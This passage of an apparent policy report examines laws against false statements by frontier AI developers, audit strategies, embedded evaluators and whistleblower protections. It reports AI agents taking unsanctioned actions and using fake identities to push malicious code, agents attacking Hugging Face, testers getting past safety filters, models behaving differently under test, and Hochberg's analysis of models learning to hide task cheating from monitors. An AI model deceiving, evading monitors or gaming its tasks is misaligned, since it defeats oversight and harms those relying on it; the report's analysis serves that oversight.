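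Legislators may have meant to spare smaller companies from penalties, but then it is hard to see why they applied the ban to them. California's Attorney General could try suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets officials sue a business for breaking other laws. A drafter can avoid this uncertainty by naming all frontier developers in the penalty clause for false statements and tying the penalty to the company's size.

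### Honest mistakes

SB 53's ban exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", but it doesn't require proof that the company knew its statement was false. Without the exception, a material error would have broken the law no matter how careful the company had been. The September 2025 analysis lists the exception, along with a much lower maximum fine, among the changes that narrowed the bill after the committee first approved it.

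The exception has two parts, and a company must meet both. Take the scoring fault from section 1, which turned a 40 into a 4:

| What happened | Good faith? | Reasonable? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company checked its scoring software in the usual way and missed an obscure fault | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody checked the software, though the score was far below that of a weaker model | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
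| A manager knew about the fault and sent the report anyway | No | No | Yes |

The second row is the most useful to a regulator. Proving what a manager knew usually takes internal emails, while proving carelessness may take only the company's test logs. The law doesn't specify who must prove good faith, but courts often put that burden on whoever claims an exception. A drafter should settle this in the text, and could also require developers to keep the evidence behind each statement.

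SB 1047, an earlier and harsher California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, at one stage required developers to certify facts about a model before training it. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) objected that this made developers predict a model's abilities under threat of perjury. The objection was fair, because nobody could reliably make such predictions. SB 53 mostly avoids the problem by requiring companies to report what they have done and found.

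A stricter rule can work for simple facts that a company can reasonably be expected to know, such as who owns it. New York will require large developers to file statements naming their main owners and contacts, and the clause on false information in these statements has no good-faith exception.

### What the developer may redact

In California, a developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording.

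These rules allow the kind of lawful withholding described in section 1, and perhaps more. A developer might argue that publishing the score of 40 would advertise the model to terrorists. If the developer marks the gap as "biological test result, withheld for public safety", an official at least knows there is a result to ask for.

But no official has to approve a redaction, and the section gives no official the right to see the original on request. The Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers to get it. Since the government can usually keep a secret, the simplest remedy is for developers to send the state the unredacted copy in confidence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides a partial remedy by letting the independent auditors that large developers must hire from 2028 see unredacted versions of everything the companies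 publish under the law.

### The European Union's rule

The EU AI Act relies more on questions from the regulator. Article 91 lets the European Commission request documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

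The word "incomplete" makes a violation easier to prove. A regulator who asked for all biological test results and received only the 5 would have to show only that a result was missing, not that the answer created a false impression. The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to document adversarial testing, so a developer can't lawfully avoid bad results by not testing.

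Article 101's rule on false information covers only what a company supplies to the regulator, so a misleading blog post or interview would fall outside it. A drafter could combine California's ban on false public statements with the European power to ask questions and duty to test.

### What older laws add

Several general laws that apply to AI developers also punish false statements. These laws differ in whose deception they cover and what the authorities must prove.

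| Law | Statements it covers | State of mind | Would it reach "5 of 100"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier AI laws | Any statement about catastrophic risk from the developer's models, to anyone | Good-faith, reasonable statements are exempt | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Information supplied to the Commission | Intent or negligence | Yes |
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Statements in federal matters | Knowing and willful | Probably not, without a duty to disclose the 40 |
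| Federal Trade Commission Act | Statements likely to mislead consumers | None required | Yes in a system card, no in a confidential filing |
| Securities Rule 10b-5 | Statements connected with trading in securities | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Only if it matters to investors |
| Securities Act, section 11 | The registration statement for a share offering | None required for the company | Only if it matters to investors |

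Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to lie to the federal government about a matter within its jurisdiction, even if the speaker was not under oath and had no duty to speak. A developer that volunteers a false test result to a federal agency can therefore commit a crime, which is important now that federal AI policy relies on voluntary cooperation. Prosecutors can charge individuals as well as companies. For Congress, though, the section covers only administrative matters and committee investigations or reviews, so it would probably not cover false statements in a lobbying letter about a bill.

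Section 1001 is weakest against statements that are true but misleading. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a Chicago politician had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, the first for $110,000. When a collector working for the government asked for the full balance, he said he had borrowed $110,000. The Supreme Court held that a similar law, which bans false statements to certain lenders and agencies, doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true, and sent the case back to decide whether his statement was false. Reporting a 5 and leaving out the 40 is misleading in much the same way. Section 1001 also bans concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose the fact. A disclosure law that creates this duty therefore makes Section 1001 more useful against omissions.

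Consumer-protection law, by contrast, suits system cards and advertisements, which customers read, but hardly applies to a confidential summary that only an official sees. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their choices, and it need not prove intent. State attorneys general enforce similar laws. New York recently strengthened its own, and its Attorney General can now act against a single deceptive act, according to the National Law Review. Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* describes a further amendment meant to cover deception when either the company or the people it misleads are in New York.

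Securities law matters more each year as more AI developers become subject to it. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have long filed reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Anthropic has now filed a prospectus. Securities law lets investors sue over false statements, while the New York and Illinois frontier laws don't allow private suits. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors don't have to prove that the company knew a statement in its registration documents was false. They can also sue if those documents leave out a fact that the rules require.

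These laws can apply even to statements of belief. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained when an opinion in a registration statement can create liability. Suppose a prospectus says, "We believe our safeguards are adequate." This statement is false if the company doesn't believe it. It can also mislead if the company leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to hear, such as an objection from its own security team.

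However, a fact is material in securities law only if it matters to investors. In section 2's example, the score of 40 would cost the developer $40 million in safeguards, which would hardly matter to investors in a company worth hundreds of billions. They would care much more about a long delay to its main product. Securities law may therefore prohibit lying about the delay but not about the weapons test that caused it.

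### Does the ban teach companies to keep quiet?

When California adopted SB 53, some people who wanted AI companies to talk more about catastrophic risk worried that its ban on false statements would make the companies say less. Any statement on the subject might turn out to be "materially false or misleading", while saying nothing in an interview carries no such danger, so a cautious lawyer would tell executives to avoid the subject.

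One reply is that large developers can no longer stay completely silent. They have to publish their frameworks and summarize their risk assessments, and the ban makes them tell the truth when they do. On this view, a ban does good when combined with a duty to publish, even if it might do harm on its own.

Critics answer that the duty to publish doesn't cover podcasts and blog posts. Companies don't have to speak there, so they still have an incentive to say less. This is correct, and it doesn't contradict the reply. The law makes filings more reliable but may reduce voluntary statements, so its overall effect depends on how much officials lose when companies make fewer of them.

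Officials could lose valuable information about how likely developers think a catastrophe is. SB 53 requires no developer to state this, so officials learn it mostly from interviews and essays, such as Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent. The pressure not to speak openly is also greatest on people with unusual views, because the exception protects a sincere statement only if it was also reasonable, and a court may judge reasonableness by what most experts thought at the time. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people who contradicted the official advice turned out to be right.

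Still, the direct cost of speaking looks small. Suppose one interview in a thousand leads to a lawsuit that the company loses, at a cost of $1 million in fines and $5 million in legal fees. The average cost per interview is then $6,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers face no fine under the law. A company's lawyers may advise silence anyway, since they will get the blame for a lawsuit but no credit for a candid interview.

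There is little sign that the law discouraged executives from speaking publicly in its first year. Altman and Amodei gave their warnings at the United Nations nine months after the ban took effect. This is weak evidence, because nobody can count the interviews that executives declined, and the ban mostly doesn't cover general warnings about AI. Statements about what a company's own model did last week are more useful, and they carry the most legal risk under the ban.

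Drafters can reduce the problem and keep the ban. The law could keep the existing standard for required documents and answers to officials, where companies have time to check their facts, and punish informal remarks only if the speaker knew they were false. It could also protect sincere opinions if the speaker discloses the basis for them. An executive could then say "I think there is a 20 percent chance this goes badly, mainly because of these tests" without worrying that a court would find the number unreasonable.

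### The free-speech objection

A duty to publish forces a company to speak, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to do that. Courts are fairly lenient toward rules that require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells, a standard from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. They are much stricter toward rules that make a company express an opinion.

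A challenge to SB 53 might begin with two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about a law that made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The court held that the First Amendment applied even though those assessments were confidential.

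A developer could argue that an assessment of "catastrophic risk" is also an opinion on a controversial subject. The state can reasonably answer that SB 53 requires the developer to disclose its own procedures and results, and lets it conclude that the risk is negligible. SB 53 also covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, whereas the laws in the two earlier cases covered speech that someone might find offensive or harmful. The law firm Akerman makes a related point about the Illinois law, loosely comparing it to federal securities law because it requires disclosure without letting the state decide which models or outputs are good. SB 53 therefore looks safer from a legal challenge than the laws in the two earlier cases, though not immune.

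The two cases also affect how officials should ask about beliefs. A statute that requires developers to hand over any estimate they have already made of the probability of a catastrophe should be easier to defend than one that requires every developer to state a probability, because it demands an existing document rather than an opinion.

The First Amendment limits how far a ban on false statements can reach. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices agreed that the First Amendment protects some lies. But they accepted laws against fraud and against lying to government officials. SB 53's ban is therefore easy to defend when it applies to filings, testimony and sales material. It is harder to defend when it applies to a podcast remark about a disputed forecast, which gives drafters another reason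 to punish informal remarks only when the speaker knew they were false.

### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress can preempt state laws, meaning override them by statute. It has not yet done so for frontier AI, so SB 53 remains in force and the New York and Illinois laws are still scheduled to take effect.

*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the Trump administration's other attempts to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the FTC sought comment on a policy statement that would treat a state law as preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

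The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws in this way. It is right that an executive order alone can't repeal a state statute. The task force can still sue, but to win it would have to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law. States may also give in to the pressure before a court rules. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the suits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it.

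Two bills in Congress could change more. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the act could preempt all three state frontier laws.

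The same two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees that day. The bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Laws that apply to businesses generally would remain in force, so a state could probably still sue a developer for consumer fraud, but it might lose a ban written specifically for statements about catastrophic risk.

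On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which a state law would stand if it protected people more than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January, which improves the chances of this version. Someone would then have to decide which law is more protective, which may be hard if, for example, a federal ban had higher fines but required proof that the company knew its statement was false.

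## Checking what developers report

A state or federal duty to disclose deters false reports only if somebody can detect them. Ways of checking reports differ mainly in what the checker can see. An official who reads a company's filings sees what the company chose to write, while an evaluator who works in its office can see much of what the company does.

### Four ways to check

The easiest check is to read the documents closely, looking for contradictions and for conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. This can expose a weak report even if every fact in it is true. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the claims about models that automate AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey evidence was weak. It later published an updated review, which anticipated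 changes to the report.

This kind of review is more useful when the reviewer can see unpublished material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of its draft report, and METR then obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. But a reviewer still depends on the company to provide the right documents.

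Repeating a test checks a result directly, although two honest results can differ by chance. If a model can do about 35 percent of tasks and two teams each test it on a fresh sample of 100, their scores could easily be 10 points apart. So an agency that gets 40 where the developer reported 31 has little evidence that the developer lied. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows that some requirements cannot be enforced perfectly when the regulator sees only a model's outputs. In its theory, tests can deter every failing company without driving away any compliant one only if any random mix of failing models also counts as failing. A checklist on which a model must pass every item often breaks this condition, even if each item meets it alone.

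Repeating a test can seem to confirm a misleading report. Anyone who reran the easy round from section 1 would again get about 5 out of 100 and learn nothing about the 40.

The developer's logs would reveal the demanding round of tests, because they record which tests the company ran, when, and how many times. They can also show whether a promised test came before a release, who had access to the model weights, and what happened during an incident. But they contain only what the company recorded, and they rarely include the reasons for decisions.

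To learn the reasons, an evaluator has to talk to the staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to work inside the company, because tests of a finished model miss too much. Some of the worst harm could come from a model the company uses internally long before release. The risk also depends on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test. The argument is sound, though Apollo benefits from it because it does this kind of work.

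| Check | Statements it can test | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Beliefs and plans, if the reader gets internal papers; practices only as the company describes them | Whatever the company left out |
| Repeating tests | Test results, and some claims about safeguards | Tests the company ran but didn't report |
| Inspecting logs | Test results, practices and incidents | Unrecorded events and people's reasons |
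| Working inside the company | All five kinds, though beliefs least well | Anything outside the agreed access |

### How many reports to audit

The chance of catching a false report is the share of reports that officials audit, multiplied by the chance that an audit finds the falsehood. In section 2's example, a developer no longer gained by lying once the chance of detection passed about 0.40. If an audit finds a falsehood 60 percent of the time, officials have to audit about two in three reports (0.40/0.60) to reach that level.

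If an audit catches a false report only 30 percent of the time, a developer still expects to gain from lying even when every report is audited. The regulator therefore needs better audits or higher penalties.

Most regulators receive far too many reports to audit two-thirds of them, but frontier AI has very few companies. If ten large developers each file a summary every quarter, two-thirds of the total is about 27 audits a year. An agency could plausibly audit all 40 summaries, so it should probably put most of its effort into making each audit more likely to succeed.

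Combining checks catches many more false reports than relying on one. Suppose that reading the documents exposes 20 percent of false reports, repeating the tests exposes 40 percent, and inspecting the logs exposes 50 percent. If the checks fail independently, all three miss a false report 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24 percent of the time, so an audit that uses all three catches 76 percent of them. Officials would then need to audit only about half of the reports. The real detection rate is likely to be lower, because a falsehood that one check misses is often harder for the others to find too.

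### Which reports to audit

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study how an auditor should choose which reports to audit. Their main example is a benefits agency whose applicants may lie about their savings. Each applicant belongs to a category but may report a different one, and some categories pay more than others. The agency announces in advance how often it will audit each reported category. An audit costs money but always exposes a lie, and the liar then pays a penalty.

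Falsely reporting a category gains an applicant the payment for that category, minus the audit rate times the penalty. Suppose the agency wants no lie to be worth more than some amount u. It should then audit each category at the rate

(payment − u) / penalty

and skip any category that pays less than u, since nobody gains by faking it. Applicants whose honest payment is above u tell the truth, and those below it lie. The paper's main result is that the agency can get as close as it likes to the best possible policy by searching a short list of policies much like this one. Each policy on the list leaves one false report slightly more attractive than the others, so that all the liars choose it and the agency knows where to expect them.

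For AI developers, the "payment" is the cost of the safeguards they can avoid by giving a reassuring report. Suppose the penalty is $100 million and a developer can report its model's hazard as high, medium or low.

| Report | Safeguard costs avoided | Audit rate if no lie may pay | Audit rate if lies may gain up to $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| High hazard | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| Medium hazard | $20 million | 20% | 10% |
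| Low hazard | $40 million | 40% | 30% |

A regulator should therefore audit the most reassuring reports most often. Officials may be tempted to do the opposite, because an alarming report seems to demand attention. It does demand a response, but a company has little reason to invent a hazard that will cost it money. (Exaggerating for publicity, as section 3 discussed, is an exception.)

The policy in the last column saves money on audits, but under it developers lie if an honest report would save them less than $10 million. Those are the developers with the most dangerous models. A benefits agency might accept some lies to save money, but a government worried about biological weapons should not.

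Das and colleagues also find that, under their assumptions, the agency gains nothing by waiting to see the reports before it sets its audit rates, so a regulator could publish the rates in advance. But this result assumes so many applicants that no single one affects the overall pattern. With ten developers, a regulator can learn a lot about one report from the others. If four companies with similar models report high scores and the fifth reports a low one, the regulator should look at the fifth. It should also allow for audits that fail. If 60 percent of audits succeed, the 20 and 40 percent in the table rise to 33 and 67 percent.

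### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers began letting outside evaluators work in their offices in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

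OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organizations: METR; Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works.

| Arrangement | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment, with employee-like access | METR publishes its results; Anthropic may redact |
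| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developer | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a later test of its monitors | METR publishes; OpenAI may redact |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results about internal-only models |
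| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay can give a company time to fix a vulnerability, but a long one could keep a finding from officials until after a release.

Altman promised outside testers the same access as OpenAI's staff (see Section 3), but one group of testers, Transluce, has now confirmed in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will see a handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts, and OpenAI decides whether they get anything more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds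 Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought that OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange broader access in early 2027, so OpenAI may still keep the promise, only later than expected.

Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, include an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's careless or mistaken remark, but it also lets the company keep a true remark out of the report if no document supports it. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how that limits its conclusions.

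Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. Transluce will likewise publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Officials should read these lists, because each refusal identifies something that an agency with legal powers could ask about.

Most of the evaluators still depend on the companies in some way. METR took no payment for its first assessment inside Anthropic, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Transluce isn't taking payment either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Accenture, a consulting firm, is less independent because Anthropic pays it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and that nobody has yet set standards for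 what evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

Pooled funding would solve only part of the problem, because an evaluator may still soften a report for fear that the company won't invite it back. A legal right of access would reduce that fear.

### The first reports from inside

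On November 5, METR published two reports on its work at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes, however, that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

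METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster.

That is a legitimate reason. The redactions did not affect METR's main conclusions about risk, but they do make those conclusions hard to check. On the benchmark data, METR's estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. A reader without the redacted evidence can't easily tell which figure to believe. A government could read that evidence in confidence, and a drafter should give it the right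 to do so. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, the unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps but doesn't inform the government.

The second report shows what an insider can catch. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

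Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it was probably not false, but it left out doubt that a reader would have wanted to know about. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Testing could not have revealed the difference between the two versions. METR found it because Anthropic let it read both, for which Anthropic deserves some credit.

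### What governments may test

In the United States and Britain, government institutes have mostly tested what developers agreed to give them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies, that it had worked with both countries' institutes and had given outside assessors early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given the institutes unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the government testers found ways past the filters, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

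A government can also test competitors' models under the same conditions, which a developer can rarely do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and deliberately gave them internet access. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Some created fake identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, but official tests evidently need strong containment too.

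The European Union relies less on developers' consent. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's documents don't show whether the company complies or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model through the company's programming interface or to the source code, and it can fine a company that refuses.

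In the United States, companies also pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's summary of the September 29 agreement from section 1 (formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence). OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling this pledge, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. But the pledge as summarized sets no minimum for access. METR's six people at Anthropic would satisfy it, and arguably so would one consultant reading documents for a week. A statute based on the pledge should specify what evaluators may see, what they may publish and who pays them.

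### Models used only inside the company

Outside testing is weakest for models that a developer uses only internally, although these may be its most capable. It may use them to write code, run evaluations and produce training data. If such a model were misaligned or somebody had tampered with it, it could plant flaws in that code or corrupt its successor.

California and New York require confidential summaries of the risk from internal use, but their laws leave most of the contents to the developer. Charnock and colleagues propose a list that covers the models' capabilities, their uses, the safeguards and the company's internal rules. They would start with four questions:

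1. Which worrying behaviors does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it sees one?
2. How far do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

They suggest a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of the models changes significantly.

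Developers have several reasons to resist disclosure. Details of how a company uses its models may reveal its research strategy, and news that it has moved computing power to internal research could push its rivals to speed up. A full description of its monitors might help an attacker. These are good reasons to keep the details from the public, but publishing high-level summaries and giving regulators confidential reports would address most of these concerns.

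Developers may also fear embarrassment or new regulation if they admit that agents work for days with little supervision. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality does not change how the regulator reacts. They add that pressure to disclose could discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely, which is the strategic ignorance described in section 2.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly verify these reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can count against them later. This seems too optimistic. The record can harm the company only if someone finds evidence that contradicts it, and the company holds nearly all of that evidence when the model is internal.

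For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR study the strongest models they were using internally, including the models' raw reasoning. METR could state that, apart from exceptions it noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The public will learn less from Transluce's pilot, in which Transluce will study at least one internal-only OpenAI model but may not publish its findings about that model.

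### When an honest report is wrong

A company can also file a false report without knowing it, usually because its evidence is incomplete.

Weak testing is a common reason that reports understate a model's abilities. In 2025, METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and warned that more effort would probably have produced higher scores (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). An independent evaluator can therefore make this mistake as easily as the developer can, so officials should ask both how much effort they put into testing.

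Monitoring can also miss incidents. Suppose a company's monitors cover 60 percent of its internal AI use and catch half of the incidents there, or 30 percent of all incidents. If three incidents happen in a quarter, there is about a 34 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) that the monitors miss all three and the company honestly reports that it knows of none. Hochberg (2026) points out in *Fixed or just hidden?* that OpenAI realized its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

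Hochberg is mainly concerned with repairs that only appear to work. When a monitor catches an AI system cheating on its tasks, the developer may train the system with a penalty for each case the monitor detects. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, whether the system has stopped cheating or now cheats in ways the monitor detects less often. In Hochberg's mathematical model, the penalty restores honest work on tasks the system is confident it can solve, but can lead to concealed cheating on the others.

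The error in the company's report can be large. Suppose a model cheats on 12.5 percent of tasks and the monitor catches 80 percent of those cases, so the monitor flags 10 percent of tasks. After the repair, the model cheats on 10 percent of tasks but the monitor catches only 20 percent of those cases, so it flags 2 percent of tasks. The company sees flagged cheating fall by 80 percent and reports that the repair worked, although actual cheating has fallen by only 20 percent.

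Hochberg recommends a second, independent monitor that plays no part in training the model or choosing which version to release. If a repair sharply reduces the first monitor's alarms but not the second's, it has probably failed. Some repairs carry less of this risk, such as removing the flaw that made cheating worthwhile or rewarding a model for honestly reporting that it can't solve a task. Hochberg also proposes that developers report incidents, repairs and the results of independent checks to an independent body.

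Officials can tell these mistakes from lies more easily if the rule requires developers to state the limits of each report: how hard the testers tried, what share of internal use the monitors cover, how often the monitors catch planted examples, and who besides the developer confirmed a repair. Instead of writing "we know of no incidents", a developer would write "we know of no incidents, and our monitors would have caught about 30 percent of any that occurred". An official can act on the second statement, and if an incident comes to light later, the company can show that it never claimed to have ruled one out.

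## Protecting employees who report to regulators

Employees often know whether their company's report is honest, because they ran the tests and built the monitors it describes. Someone who watched a model complete 40 of the 100 weapons tasks in section 1 knows that reporting "5 of 100" is misleading. Employees also hear how managers talk about risk in private, so they can compare the company's testimony with what its leaders seem to believe.

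Employees who report to regulators can greatly raise the chance of detection. Suppose ten people know about the 40 and each has a 5 percent chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. That is roughly the break-even detection probability in section 2, provided the authorities can prove what they are told. If each person's chance is only 2 percent, the chance that at least one reports falls to about 18 percent.

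To report a false statement, an employee also has to know what the company told the government, but a tester may never see the confidential summary that went to the state. A law could require developers to show each filing to the staff whose work it describes.

### How often employees expose fraud

The best evidence comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who exposed all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the 216 cases, more than any other group, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). A 2007 draft of the paper put the employees' share at 19 percent, compared with 16 percent for industry regulators, 14 percent each for auditors and the media, and 6 percent for the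 SEC.

Money seems to influence whether people report wrongdoing. People who expose fraud against the US government can collect part of what it recovers, and the 2007 draft found that such payments influenced detection without increasing frivolous suits. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a firm that represents whistleblowers, attributes to their tips nearly $53 billion, around 70 percent of what the government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. That figure is a share of dollars recovered, not of cases, so it isn't comparable with the 17 percent.

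These figures cover only discovered frauds, and they may not apply to AI. Accounting fraud breaks clear rules, whereas an AI researcher may worry about something no law forbids. But journalists and auditors can see little of what happens inside an AI laboratory, so employees are probably more important as sources of information there than in the average company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, news broke that OpenAI had been making departing employees choose between signing a restrictive agreement and losing equity they had already earned. The agreement would have barred them for life from criticizing the company, even based on public facts, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI soon apologized and promised to drop the terms from future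 contracts.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Lawyers for OpenAI employees also wrote to the SEC, arguing that the agreements broke its rule against contracts that stop people from reporting securities violations.

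Under that rule, a company breaks the law by imposing such a contract, even if the contract never silences anyone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

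OpenAI's promise bound only OpenAI, and LawAI points out that companies in most places can still demand broad agreements from employees. California's SB 53 has since barred frontier developers from signing contracts that prevent certain employees from making protected reports.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the executive had objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns weeks earlier. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused the executive of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may decide that speaking up isn't worth the risk.

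### Who may report, and about what

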